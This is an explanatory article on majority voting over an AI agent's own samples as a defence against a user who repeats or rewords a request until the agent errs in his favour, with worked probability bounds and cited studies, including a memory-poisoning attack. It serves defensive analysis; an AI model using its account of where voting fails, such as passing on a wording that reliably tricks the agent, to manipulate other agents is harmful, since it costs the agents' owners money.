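# Majority voting over an AI agent's own samples as a defence against repeated tries

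## What is an internal vote, and what attack is it meant to weaken?

In an internal vote, an AI agent privately draws several answers to the same input and acts on the most common one. Machine-learning researchers have used this procedure, called self-consistency, since 2022 to make language models more accurate. It can also defend against repeated tries. An agent that answers partly at random will occasionally make a mistake that benefits the person asking, and a person who can ask again without penalty can keep asking until that happens. If the agent votes first, it acts on a rare mistake only when that mistake is the most common answer among its samples.

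Most experiments on voting measure accuracy, which is a different property from resistance to repeated asking. The case for voting as a defence rests largely on calculation.

### Why the same request gets different answers

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax formula turns these scores into probabilities, and software called the decoder usually draws the next token at random according to those probabilities. The new token is added to the text, and the model scores the vocabulary again.

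Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why agents vary between runs, work through a small example with a customer-support agent. It has four possible next steps, with invented scores: look up the order (2.5), escalate the case to a human (1.35), ask for clarification (1.0) or deny the request (−1.0). The probability of step i is

exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where z_i is the score of that step and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance enters the choice. The same four scores give these probabilities at three temperatures:

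| Next step | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up order | 86.9% | 63.7% | 45.3% |
| Escalate | 8.7% | 20.2% | 25.5% |
| Ask for clarification | 4.3% | 14.2% | 21.4% |
| Deny | 0.1% | 1.9% | 7.9% |

At temperature 1 the agent looks up the order in about 64 runs out of 100. At temperature zero the decoder always takes the most likely token. Even then, as Hydari and Iqbal explain, a commercial service may give different outputs for the same input, because it processes many customers' inputs together and tiny numerical differences can decide a near tie between two tokens. Some developers cannot reduce the randomness at all. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, that model ignores any temperature a developer sets.

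Small differences between samples grow because each token becomes part of the input for the next. One unusual draw can change the rest of the text, which in an agent may end in a command to look up an order or to pay out money. Models that reason before answering have more room to diverge. In *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026), which tests models on the guessing game matching pennies, a model answers in a single token when reasoning is switched off but writes many tokens first when it is on.

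A vote counts only the agent's final answers. A request is the exact input to the agent, including its wording and any attached material. For a fixed request, the answer distribution is the probability that the agent gives each possible final answer. Different chains of reasoning can end in the same answer, so an answer's probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the chains that lead to it. The modal answer is the most probable one, and the margin is the difference between its probability and that of the second most probable answer.

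Suppose a customer asks a shop's refund agent to pay a claim that the shop's policy does not cover. The agent refuses in 90 percent of runs and wrongly approves in 10 percent, figures assumed for easy arithmetic. Refusal is the modal (most common) answer, with a margin of 80 percentage points. The exploitable share, q, is the probability that one sampled answer is one the customer wants and the shop does not, so here q is 0.1. Approvals of valid claims would not count towards q, since the shop wants to pay those.

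Real agents do vary in this way. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) run each task several times and score an agent's consistency on it as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. The refund agent would score 0.64 on the bad claim. Across 15 models and two benchmarks, the researchers find that recent gains in capability have brought only small improvements in overall reliability, which includes consistency. They study natural variation, not deliberate attacks.

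### How the agent votes

The procedure has four steps.

1. The agent receives a request and runs the model k times on that identical input. Each run starts afresh and produces its own chain of reasoning. The number k is the vote count.
2. A parser, a small program that reads the model's text, extracts the final answer from each run and discards the reasoning.
3. The agent counts how often each final answer occurs.
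4. The agent acts on the answer with the highest count. The person who made the request sees only that answer.

The count is informative only if the runs differ. *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (2026) notes that every method that samples a model repeatedly needs some source of variation, because without it the model repeats the same result. If the decoder always took the top token, five votes would in principle be identical.

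If an agent can move money, the k answers also have to remain proposals until the votes are counted. A refund agent that issued a credit during each run would have paid before it voted.

The designer has to choose how to handle ties and unreadable answers. In its voting experiments, *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage* (2026) breaks ties at random among the leading answers and doesn't count a response with no readable answer as a vote. Those rules are sensible for measuring accuracy, but a shop worried about bad refunds might prefer to refuse the refund when there is a tie.

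People usually call the procedure majority voting, but it is really plurality voting, because the answer with the most votes wins even if it gets no more than half of them. If ten runs produce four approvals, three refusals and three escalations to a human, approval wins with 40 percent of the vote. When there are only two possible answers, as with the refund agent's choice between approving and refusing, the two rules agree if k is odd and no run abstains.

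Vote splitting can become serious when the agent answers in free text. *SMSR* (2026), which presents a defence for agents whose long-term memory an attacker has poisoned, describes a "consistent minority effect". The attacker's false claim comes out in nearly the same words every time, while the honest answers, such as "I don't know", vary in wording. A program that compares exact strings then splits the honest vote, and the false claim wins with a minority of the answers. Counting verdicts instead of exact strings cut the attack's success rate about 2.5-fold, to 37.8 percent. The attacker in this test planted false memories rather than repeating a request. For a refund agent, the result suggests reducing every run to one of a few fixed outcomes before counting.

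### Where the method came from

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced the method to raise accuracy on reasoning problems, not to resist attacks. They reasoned that a hard problem usually has several routes to its one correct answer, while mistakes tend to lead to different answers, so correct chains of reasoning should agree with each other more often than incorrect ones. The method needs no extra training and no second model to judge the answers, but it does need a fixed set of possible answers, or at least a way to tell whether two answers agree.

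Their formula selects the answer a that maximises Σ 1(a_i = a), where a_i is the final answer of run i and the term is 1 when the two match and 0 otherwise. This is a plurality rule, although they call it a majority vote. In their best-known result, Google's PaLM-540B model answered 56.5 percent of the grade-school mathematics problems in the GSM8K test correctly when it always chose the most likely next token. With 40 sampled answers per problem, at temperature 0.7, the vote was right 74.4 percent of the time. This result measures accuracy, and current models have long overtaken PaLM-540B.

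*When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) still uses the method as the baseline for newer methods, and *Mind the Gap* (2026) applies it to security software. *Mind the Gap* describes a guard for decentralised autonomous organisations, which are online bodies whose members vote on proposals that then run as code. The guard looks for proposals whose code does something other than what their description says, and takes a vote over five private passes of reasoning. On 144 labelled proposals, the share of malicious ones it caught rose from 93.2 percent with one pass to 97.7 percent with three, and did not rise further with more passes. This is close to using voting as a defence, but it too measures accuracy, since the test does not include an attacker who resubmits a rejected proposal until the guard lets it through.

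### The outside resampler

An outside resampler is someone who repeats a request to an agent that does not remember earlier tries, and keeps the first favourable answer. The customer with the bad claim does this by opening a new chat after each refusal and pasting in the same message.

Resampling works only if each try starts from the same point. Hydari and Iqbal describe an agent's state as the user's goal, the conversation so far, the agent's memory and retrieved documents, its tools, and its environment, such as the order database. If a refusal leaves a trace in what the model reads next time, perhaps a note in the customer's file, the second try is a different request with its own answer distribution. The resampler therefore needs a reset that removes all such traces.

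The attack also requires that each try take little effort and that one approval outweigh many refusals. A refusal takes a minute of the customer's time and isn't binding, while a single approval leads to a payout. If the agent's first refusal were final, the customer couldn't try again.

Under these conditions the resampler's chance is simple to calculate. One try fails with probability 1 − q. If the tries are independent, m of them all fail with probability (1 − q)^m, so the probability of at least one success in m attempts is

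1 − (1 − q)^m

The refund agent is right nine times out of ten, so ten attempts all fail with probability 0.9^10, or about 0.35, and the customer gets the refund with probability 65 percent. The probability of at least one success is 41 percent with five attempts, 90 percent with 22 and 99 percent with 44.

A resampler who never gives up makes 1/q attempts on average. To derive this, let E be the average. He always makes the first attempt, and with probability 1 − q it fails and he still has E attempts to go on average. So E = 1 + (1 − q)E, which gives E = 1/q, or ten attempts in the example. The median is seven, lower than the mean because a few very unlucky runs pull the mean up. A resampler who gives up after ten failures makes 6.5 attempts on average.

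The mean number of attempts also determines when repeating a request is profitable. If each attempt costs the resampler c dollars, counting time, fees and risk, a refund costs c/q dollars on average. At q = 0.1, repeating a request for a 50-dollar refund is profitable on average if each attempt costs less than 5 dollars.

*COGNITION* (2025) applies the same formula to attackers who use AI models to solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to try to keep out automated visitors. It too calculates the success rate over repeated tries from the measured rate for a single attempt, holding the attacker's prompt and settings fixed. In a separate experiment, the attacker can review failed attempts and change strategy. This attacker is stronger than the outside resampler considered so far, who sends the identical request each time and learns nothing between tries.

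### The most common answer against the best one

The agent and the resampler both sample repeatedly from the same answer distribution, but the agent takes the most common answer, while the resampler takes the best one he gets.

Machine-learning researchers know both operations well. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (2026) compares the plurality vote with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) similarly compares voting with "best-of-N" sampling, in which a developer generates many answers and keeps the best. Best-of-N needs a reliable way to recognise the best answer, and a biased judge can make the extra samples useless. The outside resampler does not have this problem, because anyone can tell an approved refund from a refused one.

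Developers often report pass@k to show an agent's ability, but it is misleading for an agent under attack. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on multi-stage analytical tasks, also reports a stricter measure, pass^3, which requires the agent to be right on all three attempts. If the refund agent faced the bad claim three times, it would be right at least once with probability 99.9 percent and right every time with probability 72.9 percent. The remaining 27.1 percent is the resampler's chance of success in three attempts, so the agent's owner should look at the stricter measure.

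On one group of tasks in DMAIC-Bench, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the same score on both measures, so it got each task either right all three times or wrong all three times. Repeated tries gain little against an agent this consistent. These scores also measure accuracy with no attacker present.

With an internal vote, the resampler can still try again, but each try is decided by a majority of k answers instead of a single answer. The remaining tail, q_k, is the probability that such a vote still favours the resampler. It replaces q in both formulas, so at least one of m attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − q_k)^m, and the mean number of attempts is 1/q_k. If voting cut the refund agent's 10 percent to 1 percent, the probability of success within ten attempts would fall from 65 percent to 9.6 percent, and the mean would rise from 10 attempts to 100. Adding samples to the vote shrinks the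 tail when refusal is the agent's most likely answer. If the most likely answer is the mistake, called a wrong mode here, more samples reinforce it, as *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) warns.

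## How fast does the exploitable share shrink as votes are added?

If a request has two possible outcomes and the agent's samples are independent, the chance of a wrong majority can be calculated exactly from q, the chance that a single sample is wrong, and k, the number of votes. At q = 0.1, eleven votes cut the chance of a wrong answer from one in ten to about one in 3,400. It falls much more slowly when q is close to one half, because the wrong answer is then almost as common as the right one. These figures are calculated and apply to one fixed request.

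It is reasonable to start by assuming that votes are independent when an agent begins each run afresh. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, point out that the standard formulas for independent votes hold exactly when a system draws answers from one fixed distribution, with the same prompt and settings, and reduces each answer to one of two verdicts. Changing the model version or serving conditions between samples would break the assumption.

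### The exact tail

Suppose the refund agent takes three votes on the bad claim. The customer wins if two or three of the runs approve. Two approvals and one refusal can come in three different orders, each with probability q²(1 − q), and three approvals have probability q³. So

q_3 = 3q²(1 − q) + q³ = 3q² − 2q³

which is 0.028 at q = 0.1. For any odd k, the customer needs at least (k + 1)/2 approvals. The number of approvals follows a binomial distribution, and the remaining tail is the upper part of it:

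q_k = Σ C(k, j) q^j (1 − q)^(k − j), summed over j from (k + 1)/2 to k

Here C(k, j) is the number of ways to choose which j of the k runs approve. The formula gives these values:

| Votes (k) | q = 0.05 | q = 0.1 | q = 0.2 | q = 0.3 | q = 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.0073 | 0.028 | 0.104 | 0.216 | 0.425 |
| 5 | 0.0012 | 0.0086 | 0.058 | 0.163 | 0.407 |
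| 11 | 0.0000058 | 0.0003 | 0.012 | 0.078 | 0.367 |
| 21 | 0.0000000011 | 0.0000014 | 0.00097 | 0.026 | 0.321 |

At q = 0.1, the mean number of attempts before a success rises from 10 with a single sample to 36 with three votes, 117 with five and about 3,400 with eleven. At q = 0.3, eleven votes raise it only from 3.3 to 13, and at q = 0.45 only from 2.2 to 2.7. Even with 101 votes at q = 0.45, each attempt succeeds with probability of about 0.156, or roughly once in every six or seven attempts.

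The underlying result is Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785. If voters are independent and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the probability that the majority is right approaches one as the number of voters grows.

A short argument shows why, and also how much each extra pair of votes is worth. Start with an odd number of votes and add two more. The new votes can change the result only if the old result hung on a single vote. If approval led by one, two refusals overturn it. If refusal led by one, two approvals overturn it. Subtracting the second probability from the first gives the reduction in the tail:

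q_k − q_(k+2) = C(k, (k + 1)/2) × (q(1 − q))^((k + 1)/2) × (1 − 2q)

The last factor, 1 − 2q, is the margin when there are only two answers. At q = 0.1 it is 0.8, and going from one vote to three takes 0.072 off the original 0.1. At q = 0.45 it is 0.1, and the same change takes only 0.025 off 0.45. If q is above one half, the factor is negative and extra votes help the attacker.

Accuracy measurements also show that the effect of voting depends on whether a single try is right more than half the time. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) used GPT-OSS-120B to judge whether the work of coding agents met individual criteria. On about 80 percent of the criteria, a single judgment was right more often than not, and a majority vote of seven judgments was right 99.6 percent of the time. On the rest, voting made the judge less accurate. The experimenters sorted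 the criteria using nine runs of the same judge, which probably makes the contrast look sharper than it is.

### Measuring q before relying on the table

An agent's owner has to estimate q, and a modest error in q becomes a large error in q_k. Suppose the agent approves the bad claim in 10 of 100 tests. A 95 percent confidence interval for q is then about 0.05 to 0.18. With eleven votes, q_k is about 1 in 170,000 at the lower end of that interval and about 1 in 150 at the upper end.

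*Estimating the Self-Consistency of LLMs* (Nowak, 2025) analyses a closely related quantity, the probability that one sample disagrees with the model's more probable answer. For a yes-or-no request, this is the smaller of p and 1 − p, where p is the probability of a yes. The obvious estimate is the share of samples that give the less common answer. Nowak proves that this estimate is too low on average, by up to about 0.04 with 100 samples, and that the bias is worst when the two answers are equally likely. The bias arises because, near a tie, the less common answer in the sample may not be the model's less probable one. An owner who knows that approval is the wrong answer can avoid this bias by using the share of approvals, even when they are the majority.

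### Votes against attempts

The exact sum is easy for a computer but does not show how the number of votes should grow with the number of attempts. A simple upper bound does. Consider one particular sequence of k answers in which at least half are approvals. If it contains j approvals, its probability is q^j (1 − q)^(k − j). Since q is below one half, each approval beyond half of the votes makes the sequence less likely, so its probability is at most (q(1 − q))^(k/2). There are no more than 2^k sequences in total. Multiplying the two gives

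q_k ≤ 2^k × (q(1 − q))^(k/2) = (4q(1 − q))^(k/2)

Each extra pair of votes multiplies this bound by 4q(1 − q), which is 0.36 at q = 0.1, 0.84 at q = 0.3 and 0.99 at q = 0.45.

Sasahara and colleagues use the same bound and also give the exact long-run rate, which matches the bound's rate. The true tail is the bound multiplied by a factor that shrinks roughly as one over the square root of k, so the bound is cautious. At q = 0.1 and eleven votes, it is 0.0036, about twelve times the exact value.

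Now suppose the owner wants to keep the resampler's total chance of success over m attempts below some level r. The chance of at least one success is never more than m times the chance of success on one attempt, so it is enough to make q_k no larger than r/m. Putting the bound in place of q_k and solving for k gives

k ≥ 2 ln(m/r) / ln(1/(4q(1 − q)))

The number of votes needed therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of attempts. At q = 0.1, if a resampler tries ten times as often, the owner needs only four or five more votes. The table below gives the smallest odd number of votes that keeps the total risk to at most 1 percent.

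| Attempts (m), at q = 0.1 | Votes by the bound | Votes by the exact tail |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 | 9 |
| 100 | 19 | 13 |
| 1,000 | 23 | 19 |
| 10,000 | 29 | 23 |
| 1,000,000 | 37 | 31 |

The main attraction of voting as a defence is that the votes needed per request rise very slowly with the number of attempts, while the resampler's work rises in proportion to it. But the number of votes also depends heavily on q. Keeping the chance that any of 1,000 attempts succeeds to the same 1 percent takes exactly 105 votes at q = 0.3 and about 1,800 at q = 0.45.

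The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent. *LaCache* (2026), which presents a defence for systems that reuse a stored AI answer when a new question resembles an old one, applies the formula 1 − (1 − q)^m to an attacker with many candidate inputs. For one type of attack, the formula gives a 19.0 percent chance that at least one of 50 candidates gets through, and a simulation gave the same figure. The simulation drew candidates at random from a stored pool, which made them independent by design, so the match confirms the arithmetic but not that a real attacker's attempts are independent.

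### More than two possible answers

Besides approving or refusing a claim, an agent may be able to escalate it to a human, offer store credit or ask for a receipt. Let p₁ be the probability of the most likely answer and p₂ the probability of a particular rival. The rival can win the vote only if it gets at least as many votes as the most likely answer.

To bound the chance of that, score each sample +1 if it is the rival, −1 if it is the modal answer and 0 otherwise. The rival draws level or overtakes when the total score S is zero or more. For any number t above one, t^S is at least 1 whenever S is zero or more, so the probability of that event cannot exceed the average value of t^S. Because the samples are independent, this average is

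(p₂t + p₁/t + 1 − p₁ − p₂)^k

It is smallest when t = √(p₁/p₂), which gives

P(rival draws level or wins) ≤ (1 − (√p₁ − √p₂)²)^k

With only two possible answers, the expression in the outer brackets equals √(4q(1 − q)), so this bound generalises the earlier one.

The squared difference of square roots is also the exponent in a theorem of Feng, Alonso and Odonnat (2025), in *Optimal Self-Consistency for Efficient Reasoning with Large Language Models*. In their theorem p₁ and p₂ are the two highest probabilities in the answer distribution, and the probability that a vote of k samples misses the modal answer is at most

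exp(−k((√p₁ − √p₂)² + ε))

where ε is a correction that disappears as k grows, at a rate of about (log k)/k. The theorem therefore describes the speed of the fall over many votes better than it predicts the result of five.

Feng and colleagues' main technical difficulty was the number of rival answers. A simple bound adds up the chances of all the rivals, but on a mathematics question with a free-text answer, any whole number could be a rival. They put all the rare answers into a single group whose combined probability is still below p₂. They prove that this grouping can only make the vote more likely to fail, so a bound for the grouped vote also covers the original one.

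Other bounds use the plain margin, p₁ − p₂. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) proves that a plurality vote misses the modal answer with probability at most (A − 1) × exp(−k(p₁ − p₂)²/2), where A is the number of possible answers. *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* (2025) finds that 2 ln(1/δ)/(p₁ − p₂)² votes are enough to reduce the error to δ.

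How fast the vote settles depends on the ratio between the probabilities of the top two answers, as well as the margin. For example, the margin is 0.1 both for a request whose top two answers have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4 and for one where they have 0.2 and 0.1. The exponent of Feng and colleagues is about 0.0056 for the first request and 0.017 for the second, so the vote settles about three times as fast for the second. A lead of 0.1 is easier to detect when the leader is twice as common as its rival than when it is only a quarter more common.

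For an agent under attack, these results are conservative in one respect, because they bound the chance that any answer other than the most likely one wins, while the owner cares only about answers that favour the resampler. If the refund agent mistakenly escalates a bad claim to a human, the shop loses staff time but no refund.

The number of votes needed also depends on how the agent counts them. Suppose it refuses the bad claim in 70 percent of runs, escalates it in 20 percent and approves it in 10 percent. If the three outcomes compete separately, the bound requires 37 votes to reduce the chance of approval to 1 in 100,000. If the agent counts refusals and escalations together as "do not pay", the split is again 90 percent to 10, and 23 votes are enough. The agent can choose between refusing and escalating after the vote.

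Feng and colleagues also compared their exponent with data from language models. They collected 100 answers per question from Llama and Qwen models on standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge and graduate-level science. They then drew votes of different sizes from those stored answers, measured how often each vote missed the modal answer, and fitted an exponential curve for each question. The results for four pairs of model and test, all at temperature 0.8, were:

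| Model and test | Slope of measured decay rate against exponent | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, MMLU | 1.22 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | 1.32 | 0.98 |
| Qwen2.5-MATH-7B, MATH | 1.54 | 0.86 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, GPQA-Diamond | 1.47 | 0.98 |

A slope above 1 means that errors fell faster than the exponent alone implies, as one would expect from an upper bound. The high correlations suggest that the exponent ranks questions well, since those with a larger exponent settled faster. But the researchers drew every vote at random from a stored set, so the votes were independent by construction. Their experiment tests the formula on realistic answer distributions. It does not test whether fresh calls to a model are independent, or whether voting stops an attacker. The error also falls exponentially only on each question separately, and the average over a whole benchmark falls more slowly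 because some questions are close to a tie.

### Ties

With an even number of votes, the result depends on how the agent breaks ties. If it flips a fair coin, the last vote doesn't shrink the tail. Two votes leave the tail at q² + ½ × 2q(1 − q), which equals q, the same as with one vote.

The same happens at every even number of votes, as *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* proves. For example, adding a fourth vote to three matters only when it turns a 2–1 result into a tie. The probability that approval was ahead and the fourth run refuses is 3q²(1 − q)², and so is the probability that refusal was ahead and the fourth run approves. A coin toss settles each tie, so the customer loses half of the first probability and gains half of the second, which leaves the overall chance of approval unchanged.

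Treating a tie as a refusal makes the extra vote useful. At q = 0.1, four votes then leave a tail of 0.0037, compared with 0.028 if a coin flip breaks the tie and 0.052 if the agent approves on a tie. The tail is even smaller than the 0.0086 left by an ordinary majority of five, because the rule requires three approvals out of four. However, this rule also makes the agent refuse more honest claims.

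### Requiring more than a majority

The agent can make the same trade-off on purpose by requiring a larger majority before it takes a risky action. Suppose it approves a bad claim in 10 percent of runs and an honest one in 90 percent. The following table shows how the results change as the majority required for payment increases.

| Approvals needed | Bad claim approved | Honest claim approved |
|---|---|---|
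| 3 of 5 | 0.0086 | 99.1% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.00046 | 91.9% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00001 | 59.0% |
| 6 of 11 | 0.0003 | 99.97% |
| 8 of 11 | 0.0000012 | 98.1% |

Requiring five unanimous votes keeps the total risk over 1,000 attempts to 1 percent, which would take 19 votes under simple majority, but it also rejects 41 percent of honest claims. Requiring 8 approvals out of 11 lowers both the risk and the share of honest claims rejected, but takes six more runs. Honest customers can also ask again, and under the unanimous rule they would need 1.7 attempts on average. The strict rule is therefore mostly a nuisance for them, unless they take the first refusal as final.

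Stricter voting rules help most where a simple majority barely works. At q = 0.45 with five votes, the tail is 0.407 under a simple majority and 0.45^5, or 0.018, under a rule that requires unanimity.

The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz studied this trade-off in organisations that screen proposals, and Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, apply it to language models. They measure the loss from a rule as

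(share of good cases rejected) + κ × (share of bad cases accepted)

The weight κ combines how common bad cases are, relative to good ones, with how much worse a wrong approval is than a wrong refusal. The best threshold provably never becomes more lenient as κ rises. With the refund agent's figures and five votes, a simple majority is best when κ is between 1/9 and 9, four out of five is best between 9 and 729, and unanimity is best only above 729. A resampler raises κ because each repeat of the bad claim adds another bad case.

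Li and Hai then tested threshold rules on 174,384 votes from 28 language models, which checked facts, mathematical solutions, computer programs and the truth of answers. They chose thresholds on half of the items and measured the loss on the other half. On their scale, the average loss was 60.25 under simple majority and 52.50 when they chose the threshold based on the loss from errors, assuming independent votes. It fell further, to 50.77, when they allowed for errors that the voters shared. The test measured losses from errors on labelled cases, many of them judged by committees of different models, and included no attacker.

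Requiring unanimity can become impractical as votes are added. An honest claim that each vote approves 90 percent of the time would pass 16 unanimous votes only 19 percent of the time. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) tested a rule that rejects a solution if any of 16 sampled judgments rejects it. The paper limited how many correct solutions a rule could reject, and replaced any rule that broke the limit with one that passes everything. As a result, the 16-vote rule caught no wrong solutions in most settings, although it caught 82.9 percent in some.

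Votes also often split when the majority is right. Sasahara and colleagues calculate that with 20 votes, each right 90 percent of the time, the majority is right more than 99.999 percent of the time, yet at least two votes fall on each side in about 61 percent of cases. An owner who treats every disagreement as a warning would get many false alarms. The size of the lead is more informative than disagreement alone. With 14 votes that are each right 70 percent of the time, the majority is right 93.8 percent of the time overall, but only 84.5 percent when the vote is 8 to 6.

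Stronger agreement may be less informative than the binomial model implies. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* tests when a system should replace its majority answer with one from a second set of eight outputs. Requiring more agreement among the eight made replacements rarer but not reliably better. With more accurate helpers, the share of replacements that corrected a mistake fell from 84 percent when seven had to agree to 54 percent when all eight did. The unanimous cases covered only five distinct questions, so the drop may be due to chance.

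### Prices and other numerical answers

Some agents answer with a number, such as a price. Exact prices may rarely repeat, so picking the most common one does not work well. Averaging the samples is the natural substitute.

Suppose a shop's agent makes offers for used phones, and its offers for a given phone are normally distributed with a mean of $200 and a standard deviation of $20. A customer who asks 100 times and keeps the best offer can expect one about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, or $250. If the agent averages k private quotes before making each offer, the standard deviation falls to $20/√k, and the best of 100 offers is about $50/√k above the mean. With 25 quotes per offer, the customer's expected best offer falls from about $250 to about $210.

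The resampler's gain shrinks much more slowly than his chance of success does in a yes-or-no vote. Each additional pair of samples there shrinks the bound on his chance by the same factor, whereas halving the gain always takes four times as many samples. The number of attempts still matters little. To keep the expected gain to $5, the agent needs about 100 quotes per offer against a customer who asks 100 times and about 170 against one who asks 1,000 times.

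Averaging is also vulnerable to rare, very large mistakes. A single quote of $5,000 among 25 would raise the average by about $190 but hardly change the median, the middle quote by size. The median exceeds a given price only if more than half of the quotes do, so the binomial tail applies again, with q as the probability that one quote is above that price. If 10 percent of quotes are above $226, the median of eleven has a probability of 0.0003 of exceeding it. However, when quotes follow a normal distribution, the median of a large sample varies about 25 percent more than the average.

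These figures for prices are also calculations. Feng and colleagues leave numerical answers to future work and suggest the statistical literature on means and medians as a starting point. Neither the mean nor the median corrects an agent whose typical quote is too generous. If both are $20 too high, every customer gains about $20 on the first try.

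## What if the attacker can reword the request?

Extra votes shrink the tail exponentially only if the request stays the same. A customer whose claim fails can reword it, but the new version is a different request with its own answer distribution and q. The agent might approve one wording in 2 percent of runs and another in 60 percent. Voting removes the randomness in the agent's answers to each wording but not the differences between wordings, so a customer who can reword needs to find only one version that the agent usually gets wrong.

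### Variation within and between requests

Suppose the customer picks a wording at random and the agent samples one answer. Let X be 1 if the agent approves the claim and 0 if it refuses. For any one wording, X has mean q and variance q(1 − q). Across all wordings, the law of total variance splits the variance of X into two parts:

Var(X) = E[q(1 − q)] + Var(q)

Here E means the average over wordings. E[q(1 − q)] is the variation within requests, which comes from the agent's random sampling. Var(q) is the variation between requests. If the agent samples k answers to the same wording, the share of approvals among them has variance

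E[q(1 − q)]/k + Var(q)

More votes shrink the first term towards zero and have no effect on the second.

Suppose q follows a Beta(1,9) distribution across wordings, which covers values between 0 and 1 and has a mean of 0.1, the refund agent's usual figure. The share of wordings with q above any value x is then (1 − x)^9. Half of the wordings have q below 0.074, about 13 percent have q above 0.2, and one in 512 has q above 0.5.

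With a single sample, the variance within requests is 0.082 and the variance between differently worded requests is 0.008, so about 91 percent of the variation is sampling noise. With eleven votes, the variance within requests falls to 0.0074, and differences between wordings make up more than half of the total. An owner who looked only at single answers might therefore overestimate how much of the problem voting would solve.

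### What rewording does to the tail

The average tail across wordings is the average of q_k over the Beta distribution. For three votes, q_k is 3q² − 2q³. Under Beta(1,9), the average of q² is 1/55 and the average of q³ is 1/220, so the average tail is 3/55 − 2/220, or 0.045. The table below gives the average tail for other vote counts, along with the tail for an agent with q = 0.1 on every wording.

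| Votes (k) | Tail if q is always 0.1 | Average tail under Beta(1,9) | Mean attempts, new wording each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 3 | 0.028 | 0.045 | 22 |
| 5 | 0.0086 | 0.027 | 36 |
| 11 | 0.0003 | 0.012 | 84 |
| 21 | 0.0000014 | 0.0065 | 155 |
| 101 | under 10⁻²² | 0.0027 | 370 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.0020 | 512 |

Without a vote, a customer who rewords the request every time needs ten attempts on average, the same as if q were 0.1 on every wording. With eleven votes, that customer needs 84 attempts on average, but would need about 3,400 if q were 0.1 on every wording.

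The average tail has a floor because a very large vote still approves every wording with q above one half. Under Beta(1,9), the share of such wordings is (1/2)^9 = 1/512, or about 0.002. However many votes the agent takes, a customer who keeps trying fresh wordings needs only about 500 attempts on average to get an approval.

The customer only has to do that search once. When the vote takes many samples, the agent nearly always gives the same decision for a given wording, so a wording that has worked will keep working, and the customer can pass it on to others.

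The floor depends heavily on how widely q varies, even if its mean stays at 0.1. Under Beta(1,9), the standard deviation of q is 0.09. If it is 0.065 instead, as under Beta(2,18), only one wording in about 26,000 has q above one half. If it is 0.12, as under Beta(0.5,4.5), one in 67 does. An owner who knows only the average approval rate therefore can't tell whether voting will stop a customer who rewords the request.

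These calculations assume that each new wording is an independent random draw. A customer should need fewer attempts if they learn from the agent's replies which arguments come close to working. They may need more if they make only trivial changes, since similar wordings probably have similar q.

### Why the average falls more slowly than each request

Researchers who test voting on a benchmark see the same effect as a slow improvement in the average. In the per-question bound of Feng and colleagues, the chance that a vote misses the modal answer falls roughly as exp(−rk), where r is (√p₁ − √p₂)². The average over a collection of questions is

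∫ exp(−rk) f(r) dr

where f(r) describes how r is distributed across the questions. After 100 votes, a question with r = 0.1 has an error of about 0.00005, while one with r = 0.001 still has an error of about 0.9. The quick questions soon contribute almost nothing, and the near ties make up the rest of the average.

The rate can be estimated with a rough argument. After k votes, the vote has settled most questions with r well above 1/k and few with r well below it, so the average error is roughly the share of questions with r below 1/k. If two answers have probabilities ½ + d and ½ − d, r is about 2d² when d is small, so r is below 1/k when d is below about 1/√(2k). If the values of d are spread evenly near zero, the average error is therefore roughly proportional to 1/√k. Under this power law, halving the average error takes four times as many votes.

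Feng and colleagues prove this 1/√k rate for two families of imaginary benchmarks, including one that spreads the top two probabilities evenly over every possible pair. In another family, built so that near ties are rare, the average error fell faster but still as a power law. On real benchmarks, they found clear power laws for questions where the model's modal answer was correct. On full multiple-choice benchmarks, which include questions where the modal answer is wrong, the error often did not fall steadily. The tests on real benchmarks measured the accuracy of small models.

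The refund example also follows a power law, with a different exponent. The excess of its average tail over the floor of 0.002 shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/k, from 0.0045 with 21 votes to 0.00075 with 101. It shrinks faster than 1/√k because the vote also settles slowly on wordings with q just above one half, where the occasional wrong result is a refusal. These refusals partly offset the occasional approvals on wordings with q just below one half.

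An average over benchmark questions weights them all equally, including the many easy ones, but an attacker will use the worst request he can find. If he tries 100 wordings with q drawn from the Beta(1,9) distribution, the chance that at least one has q above one half is 18 percent. With 1,000 wordings, it is 86 percent.

*Antares-Smaug* (2026) measures how much this choice can matter, though for defences that do not vote. It compares defended models with undefended ones on 34 attack templates, then simulates an attacker who uses whichever template works best on each item. One defence, which used a program to clean the input, cut attack success by 22 percent for the average template but by only 3 percent when the attacker could choose among all 34. Another cut it by 10 percent for the average template but raised it by 7 percent when the attacker could choose. A third cut it by 43 percent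 for the average template and still cut it by 38 percent when the attacker could choose.

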